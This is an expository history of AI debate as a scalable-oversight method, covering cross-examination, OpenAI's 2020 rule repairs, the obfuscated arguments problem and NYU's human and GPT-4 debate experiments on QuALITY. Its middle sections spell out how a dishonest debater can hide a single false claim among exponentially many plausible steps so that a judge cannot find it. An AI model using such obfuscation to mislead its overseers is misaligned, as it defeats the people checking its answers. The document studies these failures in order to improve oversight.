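Under the 2018 rules, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. Barnes and colleagues found that cross-examination extends this to NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). NEXP contains PSPACE, and theorists believe it is larger. A "yes" answer to a question in NEXP has a proof that a computer can check, but the proof may be exponentially long, so a judge could read only a tiny part of it.

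An imaginary map with 2³⁰⁰ countries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, shows why copies help. A short program reports whether any two given countries share a border. Alice claims that three colors are enough to color the map so that no neighbors match, and Bob disagrees.

Without cross-examination, Bob can ask Alice for the color of one country and then of its neighbor. Alice can answer without a coloring of the whole map by inventing each color when Bob asks and making it fit the few she has already given. Bob may run out of questions long before she has to contradict herself.

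With cross-examination, Bob puts each question to a separate copy of Alice. A copy asked about one country cannot see that Bob is also asking about its neighbor, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit. The copies can agree reliably only if Alice chose a complete coloring before the questions began. If three colors are not enough, any complete coloring gives two neighbors the same color, and Bob asks about those two. If the copies improvise, Bob asks several of them about the same country until two disagree. In both cases the judge reads only a couple of short answers, although the full coloring would be too long to write down.

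Barnes and colleagues connected this to the iceberg with the example of a very long computation. At each step, the computer's memory holds more information than the judge can read, so a debater can describe it only vaguely. The honest debater wants to find the error by repeatedly choosing the half of the computation that contains it, as in the prime-counting game of 2018. But a vague description of the midpoint may fit one version of the first half and a different version of the second half. Questioning copies of a debater settles individual details of the midpoint, so the debate can narrow again. "The iceberg's displacement" is a simpler, everyday example of such a vague description.

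The NEXP result has the same main weakness as the PSPACE result, which is that it assumes unlimited computing power. Bob needs that power to find two neighboring countries with the same color among 2³⁰⁰ countries. The result also assumes that a judge will recognize a contradiction on seeing one. This is easy with colors, but often hard when two sentences about displacement use slightly different words.

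Later theoretical work kept cross-examination in several forms. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), both debaters and the judge can question independent copies that cannot communicate. This lets one debater write out an entire computation and the other point to the location of a supposed error. The judge checks only that location, so the protocol does not need successive rounds to narrow the dispute. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses a recursive version to prove that the number of steps a judge must check need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length. In the protocol examined in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the cross-examiner either accepts each claim about a computation or stops the debate to dispute it. These results concern exact computations, so they offer little direct evidence about ambiguous prose.

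### Substitutes for copies of people

OpenAI's debaters in 2019 were human, and nobody can save a copy of a person. Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes.

One approach was backtracking, used when the honest debater asks what an earlier claim meant and gets an unexpected answer. The debate returns to the round in which the opponent made the claim, the opponent confirms the answer, and both sides replay from there, so the honest debater can choose a different objection. Once a debate runs to the end without backtracking, each debater has correctly predicted every answer that the other needed to use. This has the same effect as both committing to their meanings at the start.

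Backtracking depends on debaters acting in good faith, because a losing debater could keep demanding replays. In the worst case, the debate would take exponentially long. The team accepted this because backtracking only had to imitate a rule for AI systems, which would use real copies of the debater. In human experiments, however, the dishonest debater would be expected to cooperate with the procedure while trying hard to win.

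The other substitute used teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while their teammates debate. The debaters can write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If debater A suspects that debater B has adjusted an answer to suit the later debate, A can challenge it. B's teammate then reads the debate and the notes only up to the original statement and answers the same question. A's teammate reads everything and guesses which of the two answers came from B's teammate. A correct guess wins the whole debate.

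Barnes and colleagues had not tested this method when they described it, and a reader quickly found a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so a dishonest team that expects to lose should challenge at once, even if it suspects nothing. Penalizing wrong guesses would not remove this incentive, because a team about to lose anyway has little to fear from a penalty. The reader concluded that a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of winning.

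By December 2020 the team method was simpler. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had the absent teammate answer the cross-examination question directly, after reading the debate only up to the original statement. This removed the guessing game and gave debaters a reason to write clear notes for their teammates. *Debate update* listed both the team method and backtracking as solutions, but gave no separate results for either.

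### Repairs to the rules in 2020

Under the 2019 rules, judges decided whether a claim was more accurate and helpful with an objection than without it. But it can be awkward to decide whether a claim is true even when nobody is lying. For example, "The King of France is bald" is hard to call true or false because France has no king. Barnes and Christiano therefore based debates on questions instead of claims. Each debater wrote subquestions with answers, the opponent could propose different answers, and the judge decided which answer was better. This suited physics, where a simplified answer may be slightly false but still much better than the alternative.

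Misleading frameworks needed a separate rule change. In the ice-cube argument, both of the dishonest debater's premises were true, so an honest debater who had to recurse on one of them would lose. The new rules added a standing question to every round about which answer was better, given everything the debaters had said in that round. The honest debater could recurse on that question and argue that the premises, though true, did not support the dishonest answer. Debaters could already object to an argument's structure in 2019, but the standing question ensured that they could always raise this objection.

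The wording of a problem could also be ambiguous, leaving debaters unsure which answer was correct. Barnes and Christiano added a question-definer, a person who explained what the question meant. This person knew about as much physics as the judge, could read similar problems to learn which simplifications were normal, and saw neither the debate nor the correct answer. Debaters could then settle whether to ignore friction, for example, without using a round on it.

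Debates could also loop. In one version of the rules, a debater was picked at random to choose the subject of the next round. A dishonest debater could return to the same useless question whenever it was picked, and the debate might never reach anything a judge could decide. The fix was to deduct a small part of a debater's score each time it chose the subject. If neither debater was willing to accept the deduction, the debate ended, and if both were, one was picked at random.

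Deducting points for each choice favors a debater who knows where a real mistake is. If a win is worth 1 point and each choice deducts 0.05, an honest debater who needs five choices to expose a mistake finishes with 0.75, while a dishonest debater who uses five choices and finds no mistake finishes with −0.25. Without the deduction, a dishonest debater could use its choices to force repeated draws, which would make debate just as useless as frequent dishonest wins would.

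The last repairs concerned uncertainty. Suppose the honest debater says that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, which is correct, while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be the case, the exaggeration wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano replaced wins and losses with a scoring rule that measures how strongly the outcome favors one forecast over the other:

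score of the dishonest debater = ln(probability it gave to the outcome ÷ probability the honest debater gave to the outcome)

If the claim is true, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999 ÷ 0.98), or about 0.02. If the claim is false, it loses about 5.3, because it gave that outcome a probability of only 0.01% while the honest debater gave it 2%. On average it loses about 0.09, so it no longer benefits from exaggerating.

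The team added another rule to handle linked claims. The honest debater may know that at least one of two claims, A and B, is false without knowing which. Giving each a 50% probability does not convey this, and a reader who treated the two as independent would conclude that there is a 25% chance both are true. The rule required debaters to answer each question assuming that earlier answers to the same questioner were right. The honest debater could then give A a probability of 50% and B, assuming A, a probability of zero.

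### The cost of the added rules

With teams of two and a question-definer, a debate needs six people instead of three. The debaters also have to divide an argument into subquestions, state conditional probabilities, decide when to pay for a choice and plan their answers to cross-examination. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes called the rules "somewhat complicated" and the web interface "slightly janky". She offered honest debaters $30 an hour and ideally wanted at least five hours a week from them for at least two months, or about 40 hours each.

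The judge's job became shorter, going from an earlier target of 10 minutes to read a debate and decide to 5 minutes for the final round in the August 2020 protocol. Moving work from the judge to the debaters makes sense if the debaters will eventually be AI systems that can practice easily. But it makes human experiments harder to interpret, because a win by the dishonest debater may only mean that the honest debater had not mastered the rules.

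The new protocol also used better judges. Workers from Positly, an online recruitment service, had often been inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the team introduced a test and accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Any improvement after this change could have come from the judges as well as the rules.

The choice between conceding and challenging an objection also caused a problem. If a debate ended early, the team told the judge to assume that any conceded objection would probably have been judged valid. Barnes and colleagues doubted that this was right. Suppose the dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning and the honest debater has a 90% chance. The dishonest debater should make any objection that offers a better than 10% chance, even a bad one. The honest debater should challenge the objection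 only if doing so offers a better chance of winning than conceding it. The honest debater may therefore concede a bad objection to avoid a risk, and the judge will take the concession as a sign that the objection was good.

Cross-examination might also make AI training unstable. A dishonest debater does best if its copies all give the same answer but its opponent cannot predict that answer. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose unless they make the same move. If teammates have a predictable way of choosing rock, their opponents can choose paper, but if they choose at random, they match only a third of the time. The researchers suspected that the full game had no equilibrium, meaning no stable pair of strategies for training to settle on.

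Neither of the two main accounts of these rules reports judge accuracy, and Barnes's call for testers reports no results. The evidence that the rules helped is the judgment of the people who designed and used them. Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples. Barnes told Filan that the team thought it had fixed ambiguity and the failure to focus on the right point. The designers were well placed to notice when a familiar trick stopped working, but they published no comparison of free-text and structured debates on the same questions. Their accounts support the claim that explicit rules can block particular tricks, but do not show whether judges were right more often or which rule would have been responsible.

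The team next planned a contest in which skilled outsiders would try to win with false answers. It had also found that its rules did not stop a dishonest debater from building an argument so long that neither debater could locate the flaw.

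## The obfuscated arguments problem, 2020

Recursion and cross-examination help an honest debater who knows where the opponent's argument goes wrong. But Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with so many plausible steps that neither side can find the mistake, even though both know the conclusion is false. They called this an obfuscated argument, and in December 2020 they had no fix for it.

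An example is a set of accounts with 1,000 entries, one of which is wrong. Two accountants know from experience that the total is wrong, but they cannot explain why to the judge, who has time to check only one entry. The dishonest accountant defends the accounts and challenges the honest one to name the error. The honest accountant has to guess, and 999 times out of 1,000 the judge will find that the chosen entry is correct.

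Now suppose the accounts are right, and the dishonest accountant says they contain an error that is too hard to find. The judge checks an entry and finds it correct. This case looks almost exactly like the first to the judge.

### When an honest argument looks the same

An obfuscated argument meets three conditions:

- A few flawed steps are enough to make the whole argument invalid.
- The argument is too long for a simple search to be likely to find a flaw.
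- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

An honest argument can be as long as an obfuscated one and depend as heavily on every step, so the dishonest debater can say that it probably contains a mistake somewhere. Any step the judge checks is always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

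The honest debater could still win by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found any flaw in the honest argument, because the opponent's failure to find one would then be good evidence that the argument is sound. Barnes and Christiano gave three reasons why this might not work. The opponent might have missed a flaw, the honest debater might not know whether the opponent would have found one, or the honest debater might know this only from an intuition built on many examples, which is hard to convey in a debate.

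Irving and others had already pointed out that perfect play might require more computation than real debaters have. The PSPACE and NEXP theorems avoid this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. The new observation in 2020 was that people arguing in ordinary language could often create this problem on purpose.

### One false claim among many

Barnes and Christiano showed how the trick works in formal logic. The expression X ⇒ Y means "if X, then Y", and it is false only when X is true and Y is false.

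The dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim, F. It picks a statement A that, as far as either debater knows, has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

- **1:** A
- **2:** A ⇒ F

Claims 1 and 2 together imply F. Because F is false, exactly one of the claims is false, but neither debater knows which. It is claim 2 if A is true and claim 1 if A is false.

The dishonest debater then picks two more such statements, B and C, and supports each claim with two others:

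- **1.1:** B ⇒ A
- **1.2:** (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- **2.1:** C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- **2.2:** (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Claims 1.1 and 1.2 together imply A, while 2.1 and 2.2 imply A ⇒ F. If the debate stops here, these four claims are the leaves of the argument, the points that a judge could check directly. Exactly one leaf is false in every case:

| A | B | C | False leaf | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | 2.1 | C is true, but A ⇒ F is false |
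| True | Either | False | 2.2 | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) is true, but A ⇒ F is false |
| False | True | Either | 1.1 | B is true, but A is false |
| False | False | Either | 1.2 | B ⇒ A is true, but A is false |

If A, B and C are independent, each row has a 25% chance of being the real one.

The second step has a more complicated form than the first so that there is still only one false leaf however many times the debater splits the claims. In this form, a true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim always splits into one true and one false. If the debater had instead supported A with the claims B and B ⇒ A, B could have been false even when A was true, which might have given the honest debater a second flaw to find.

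After d rounds of splitting, the argument has 2ᵈ leaves, and a random check finds the false one with probability 1/2ᵈ.

| Rounds of splitting | Leaves | Chance that one random check finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% |

Recursion does not improve these odds, because the honest debater has to guess which half is false at every split. A debater who guessed right 80% of the time would reach the false leaf after ten splits about 11% of the time. Cross-examination does not help either, because the claims have fixed meanings and copies of the dishonest debater have nothing to be inconsistent about.

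The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. The subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends those two points in the same way. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make the wrong answer easy to defend.

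Unlike A, B and C, claims about physics bear on one another, and an expert may have a good idea which branch is wrong. A reader commenting on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of the problem, pointed out that the dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error over many leaves. The reader thought this might often be hard, and that debaters might be able to recognize when it was hard.

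### The factoring example

Spreading the error is easy when the question is about factoring. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows it is not prime, but finding the two primes is far harder. Suppose the dishonest debater says the number has no prime factors. It picks a suitable number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number.

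The honest debater can present the quick test with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater can then say that this proof must also contain a mistake that is too hard to find.

Barnes and Christiano did not believe this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. Failing to find a mistake in the proof would then be evidence that the proof is correct. They used the example because it was simple, and thought practical cases would be harder to tell apart. They noted that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

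### Evidence from the physics debates

The team published three obfuscated arguments about physics, one about an iceberg, one about a train on a circular track and one about a ball on a string. Each argument was a tree of subquestions, and each subquestion had an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers lower in the tree were supposed to imply the dishonest answer above them. In one tree, for example, answering "yes" to two subquestions was supposed to show that something speeds up.

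Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaws without going through every subquestion. At the early branches, they could not work out which half of the tree contained the mistake. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

They also began writing out honest arguments for comparison, and these were long too. One had around 30 subquestions when less than half of it was written. Another, about three icebergs, had more than 20 and had reached a leaf in only one branch. It also had a weak point where the honest debater would probably have lost. To repair it, they would have had to go back and discuss all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air.

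In the unfinished argument with around 30 subquestions, the debaters' largest disagreement about any leaf was between roughly 100% and 96%. Such small doubts can add up to a large disagreement about the conclusion. If an argument needs 17 independent claims and each has a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is just under 50%.

The judge therefore has to distinguish a practically certain claim from a very likely one. Suppose the honest debater gives a true claim a probability of 99.9% and the dishonest debater gives it 96%. Under the team's logarithmic scoring rule, the judge should favor the honest debater only if the judge is about 99% sure the claim is true. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect the judge to be that confident, although the honest debater would often need this to win.

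These trees are constructed examples, so they do not show how often the tactic would succeed. Barnes told Filan that the team "haven't robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can do this. The team had written several such arguments, reviewed them and concluded that someone could become good at making them with practice. Barnes did not think this should necessarily convince other people.

A reader noticed that in the argument about the ball, the honest debater gave the probabilities expected from someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts, and the team replied that it had not done so systematically. Those probabilities fit the team's account, but another physicist, or the same one with more time, might have found the flaw.

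Later researchers have sometimes described the evidence more confidently. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) says that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the 2020 work, and takes this as a sign that debaters may tend towards it in some settings. People trying to win did come up with the tactic, so the worry is not only theoretical. But the 2020 team published no count of how many debates the tactic decided, and AI systems may be better at it than human debaters.

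### A problem with the rules or with debate itself

The team also found obfuscated arguments in free-text debates. It gave one example in which the debaters took turns explaining and questioning an argument, and two in which they exchanged prose. How obfuscation helped the dishonest debater was harder to see in free-text debates, because that debater could also be ambiguous, misinterpret the opponent or draw attention away from a weak point. The structured rules were designed to block those tricks, which probably made obfuscation easier to recognize.

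The structured rules can make the problem worse, though, because the last round decides the whole debate. An honest debater who guesses the wrong branch can lose despite having a better case overall, and may also have to give up points each time they choose where to recurse. In free text, the judge can still consider the honest debater's general reasons for doubting the conclusion. Those reasons help only if the judge can evaluate them, and the dishonest debater can raise similar doubts about a correct argument.

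The more basic problem affects any debate in which the judge trusts a claim because the opponent has not refuted it. This trust lets a judge accept an argument too long to read, but it is reasonable only if the opponent could have found a flaw. Whether the claims are numbered or written as prose does not change the opponent's ability to find one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw.

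Barnes and Christiano expected the same problem in iterated amplification, which has no opposing debaters. In this method, a model breaks a question into smaller ones, passes them to copies of itself and combines the answers. If some of the smaller questions are too hard for the model, the final answer may be wrong, and the team saw no general way to detect this without checking the whole tree of questions. The rules for objections and replies therefore cannot be the only cause of the problem, although amplification and structured debate both rely on breaking questions into parts.

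Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their free-text debates about stories. They suggested that, in the worst case, judges could decide only when one side gives positive proof of its answer. A judge who follows this rule can avoid being fooled by an argument just because the other side fails to refute it. However, a correct answer then gets no credit if its proof is too long to show, and debate was supposed to help most in those cases.

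Barnes and Christiano described this loss in terms of complexity theory. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA (Merlin–Arthur), rather than everything in PSPACE or NEXP. For a question in MA, someone can write a complete proof of polynomial length, which the judge checks using random choices. Debate might still help with arguments too large for a person to understand unaided, but those arguments would have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

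A judge can still trust two kinds of argument after a limited search: those short enough for a debater to find a single flaw, and those robust enough to fail only if they have many flaws. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that is true if most published papers support it. If a debater says that two thirds of the papers do and the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers counted as support must be wrongly counted, so checking a few will probably expose one. If the debater says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one wrongly counted paper makes the claim false, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it.

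Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments this short or robust. An expert may have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer but be unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert's confidence may come from concepts and habits that worked on many earlier problems. A debater that has to replace these with small explicit steps may produce an argument so different from its own reasoning that the debater could not find a mistake in the argument.

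### Remedies proposed at the time

One reader suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was suspect. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons might be hard to justify in a debate. Barnes gave Filan an example from mechanics, where an argument about forces might look suspicious to someone who has found that arguments about energy are usually simpler. That suspicion comes from solving many problems, which the judge has not done. Barnes would not have known what a reasonable argument looked like in quantum physics.

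The team also considered whether obfuscated arguments had a recognizable form. They are long, depend on many steps, and do not follow the reasoning that led the debater to its answer. But honest debaters also have to spell out intuitions and shortcuts, so their arguments can have all these features. A judge who rejected every such argument would be harder to fool but would also reject many correct ones.

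Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in language the judge can understand, read each other's, and then quote short passages in the debate. The honest debater could quote an unsupported statement and demand the sentences that support it. The team replied that this would work and was close to how they imagined running debate in practice. But the method works only when the debaters can write out the entire argument, so it does not go beyond MA. If they can, they may not need an elaborate debate, because a model trained to imitate a human checker could read both arguments and look for flaws.

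Later researchers used the same idea in a protocol without recursion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the protocol would require an AI system that writes software to explain how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. They call this a significant sacrifice compared with recursion.

Shah (2021), in *[AN #132]: Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, was unsure whether obfuscation would cause trouble in practice. Shah thought methods for making AI systems robust might also help, but did not say how. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described ways of avoiding obfuscation as an area of active research.

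The OpenAI team had fixed earlier problems by changing the rules, but Barnes told Filan that this one would need a completely different approach. Barnes and Christiano thought researchers could either look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or find a way to trust what a model has learned from data without checking each conclusion through debate.

For the second option, the team was considering learning the prior, a method later renamed imitative generalization. Researchers would search for written rules that people find plausible in advance and that also help people give correct answers on known examples. If every husky in the training pictures stands in snow, a model learning to identify dog breeds might learn that snow means husky. People reading that rule would reject it in favor of one about the dog's fur and ears. Barnes told Filan that no practical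 version of the method existed yet. The team thought that experiments with machine learning models, or theoretical research, would probably be a better way to investigate it than more experiments with people.

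## Human debates on hidden texts, 2022–2023

The next debate experiments with people took place at New York University (NYU), where researchers used debates about fiction instead of physics. A physics debate can depend on a concept the judge has never encountered. When the debate is about what a story says, a debater who is right can often quote a passage that supports the answer.

### Questions that take half an hour to answer

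*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) presented 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts of up to 6,000 words, most of them science-fiction stories. The team wanted questions that nobody could reliably answer by skimming. Freelance writers read a whole text and wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. To test each question, the team gave five people 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to choose an answer. Another three or five people read the entire text before answering, and reported whether the question was ambiguous and which wrong answer was the most tempting.

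A question counts as hard if most of the skimmers got it wrong. About half of the published questions are hard, and writers earned a bonus for each one. The majority vote of three new, careful readers matched the official answer on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones, so a judge who reads only the debate is unlikely to reach 100%.

QuALITY meets the main requirements for debate questions that Irving and Askell set out in 2019. It also makes an information gap easy to create, because half an hour with a story is enough for a debater to know more about it than the judge.

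### One or two turns of written argument

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested debates in which each side wrote one argument without seeing the other's. For each question, the team kept the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. Fourteen freelance writers argued for one or the other in at most 500 characters and attached up to three excerpts from the text. For each judge who chose the answer they defended, writers earned $0.50 if it was wrong and $0.10 if it was correct, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The published data contain 2,944 arguments about 112 texts.

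The 194 judges came from Mechanical Turk and had 90 seconds per question, during which they could search the whole text. For each judgment, they had the text alone, the text with the excerpts, or the text with both the excerpts and the arguments. The study reports judge accuracy by the kind of reader the wrong answer had tempted when Pang and colleagues tested the questions.

| What the judge saw | Wrong answer tempted skimmers and full readers | Skimmers only | Full readers only |
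|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Text and excerpts | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Text, excerpts and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

The excerpts raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Accuracy was 2 to 5 points lower when judges also had the arguments, although Parrish and colleagues concluded only that the arguments had no clear effect.

Lack of time probably does not explain this. Judges who were shown arguments typically answered after 57 seconds, and in pilot tests, giving them 120 seconds instead of 60 made almost no difference. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 51 said they used the arguments and 21 said they ignored them, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Judges were also slightly more likely to choose the answer with the longer argument, even though correct arguments were no longer than incorrect ones.

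Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) suspected that the earlier arguments had failed because nobody had pointed out their flaws, so for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* they hired writers to attack those arguments. One question is about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The argument for the wrong answer is that anyone who wants captives in good condition is probably a bounty hunter. The counter-argument is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and it quotes a line in which the ship explains that its masters want to examine the passengers.

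The team tried out 32 freelance judges and kept the 16 who performed best. They gave one verdict after the first arguments and another after the counter-arguments, with five minutes for each and access to the text throughout. They could also abstain. At first, abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 60% sure of the answer, and the team later raised this threshold to 75%. These are the second verdicts:

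| Threshold for answering | What the judge saw besides the text | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Excerpts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% | Excerpts and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% | Excerpts | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% | Excerpts and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no significant difference. With the higher threshold, judges who gave an answer were right 83% of the time whether or not they had seen arguments. The counter-arguments added little to the excerpts that came with them. Between the first and second verdicts, correct answers rose by 4.1 points for judges with arguments and by 3.4 points for judges with excerpts alone.

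When the researchers checked a sample, 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers and 85% of those for incorrect answers clearly responded to the opposing argument. The researchers also rated the average argument above 7 out of 10. They thought some of the trouble came from questions of interpretation, such as a story's mood, where both answers were partly defensible.

Both studies compared debate with a strong baseline. The judges who saw no arguments still had excerpts that the writers had picked to support their case, so they benefited from much of the writers' work, and they could also look for the answer themselves. The experiments therefore tested whether prose arguments help a judge who already has well-chosen quotations and can search the source, and they showed no gain.

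### The agenda for debate without imposed structure

In 2023, Samuel Bowman of NYU and Tamera Lanham of the AI developer Anthropic wrote a research agenda for debates between AI systems. They kept the two debaters and the judge of the 2018 proposal but rejected any fixed form for moves in the debate. Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* quotes the agenda's main features and bases an experiment in training models to debate on them.

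Bowman and Lanham expected norms to emerge from training, whereas OpenAI had tried to get the same behavior by writing rules. Debaters would learn what convinces the judge, and the judge would learn from known answers which habits lead to accurate verdicts. For example, a judge who kept losing points by trusting debaters who dodge questions should start to rule against them.

The agenda also called for the judge to weigh one linear transcript, without a tree of claims or a single crux. Bowman and Lanham thought this would make the process "less brittle". The obfuscated arguments of 2020 are an example of the brittleness they wanted to avoid, since an honest debater could lose the whole debate because of one wrong choice of branch.

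Debates could also end undecided. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the agenda, Bowman (2023) said the judge might think that debater A was clear and cooperative and had answered all of B's points, yet still give each answer a 50% chance because A had not made a complete case. Bowman was content for many debates to end this way as long as the confident verdicts were right. The agenda presents this as a way to reduce the harm from obfuscated arguments.

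Bowman and Lanham admitted that their approach would make some questions extremely laborious to settle and might make others impossible. Bowman expected a successful case to be "pretty close to a proof", which could require a very long debate. The approach fails if even the simplest argument for the correct answer is too complex for any human judge, such as when proving the answer requires going through an exponential number of cases. Irving and colleagues had designed the 2018 proposal to handle such questions.

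This is a reasonable trade-off for someone who wants a few very reliable answers, but it depends on judges knowing when they have not seen enough, because a judge who is confidently wrong will not leave the debate undecided.

### How the NYU debates worked

Michael and colleagues tested a free-text protocol of this kind with people because language models could barely attempt the task. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the NYU debate team and six members of the research team.

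The debates used hard questions from the QuALITY dataset that everyone who read the full text had answered correctly. They excluded questions that readers thought needed only a sentence or two of context, because a debater could settle those with one quotation.

At the start of a debate, the judge read the question and gave each answer a probability. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that they took turns and could include verified quotes each time. Between rounds, the judge could ask questions, explain a doubt or tell a debater what to prove. The debaters also saw the judge's latest probabilities.

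Each extra round carried a small penalty for the judge but not for the debaters. Penalizing the debaters too would have given one who expected to lose a reason to argue badly and finish sooner. The software also showed the judge both debaters' statements at the same time, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write theirs.

Several of these choices came from pilots that began in the fall of 2022.

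| Choice | Reason from the pilots |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous openings | The first speaker cannot frame the question for both sides, and a dishonest debater has to invent an account before reading the honest one |
| Alternating turns afterwards | The judge can follow one line of argument more easily |
| Questions from the judge | Without them, debaters did not know which points they had won, and judges stayed confused about basic matters |
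| 750 characters per turn, 250 of them quotes | Debaters did not always fill longer turns and struggled to make a coherent case in shorter ones |
| Penalty of 0.05 points for each extra round | A judge who is 90% sure gains from another round if it raises that confidence by about 2 points |

In the pilots where the judge did not participate, opponents could bait debaters into arguing the same points repeatedly, much as in OpenAI's free-text trials of 2019. Debates also ended too early because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been. OpenAI had responded to such problems with structured rules, while the NYU team let the judge say which point still needed an answer.

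Letting judges talk to the debaters cannot be the whole remedy, because OpenAI's later free-text judges could do this too, and their debates still failed. The NYU debaters also had more than twice as many characters per turn and could prove what the source said. Michael and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the pilots and describe no pilots that used numbered claims or recursion.

The 2022–2023 debates also relaxed the 2018 rule that a debater caught in a lie must lose. Honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and in at least one debate an honest debater lied on purpose because it seemed like the best strategy. Judges only had to estimate which answer was correct, but they tended to rule against anyone caught in an obvious lie. This gives some support to the idea that norms can develop without being written into the rules, though most participants' experience in competitive debating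 and the team's regular feedback sessions on debates that had gone wrong also helped.

### Accuracy with human and AI debaters

Between February and August 2023, the team collected 413 debates and consultancies, all with human judges. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model, took the expert roles in some of them.

| Setting | Number | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
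|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Human debate was the only setting in which the average judge beat the −1 for stopping at once with even odds.

The 10-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). With samples of this size, the data are consistent with a true advantage of anywhere from almost zero to about 20 points. The result changed little when the team allowed for differences between judges (p = 0.049). In his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael cautioned that the experiment covered only one domain.

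Flawed questions limited how far accuracy could rise above 84%. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the official answer was correct. They called it completely arguable 10% of the time and incorrect about 3%. From these ratings, the team estimated that the maximum achievable accuracy was about 92.5%.

Consultancy did worse mainly because people are good at deceiving a judge when nobody contradicts them. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the correct one (74%). This largely explains why consultancy worked better with GPT-4 than with people.

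GPT-4 was also a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for people. Judges rated its engagement with the opponent's arguments 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.5 for the human debaters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes debate as ineffective with GPT-4 debaters. That is fair as a comparison with consultancy, although judges still did far better than chance. The 6-point difference between human and GPT-4 debates was not significant, but a free-text format still depends heavily on who writes the text.

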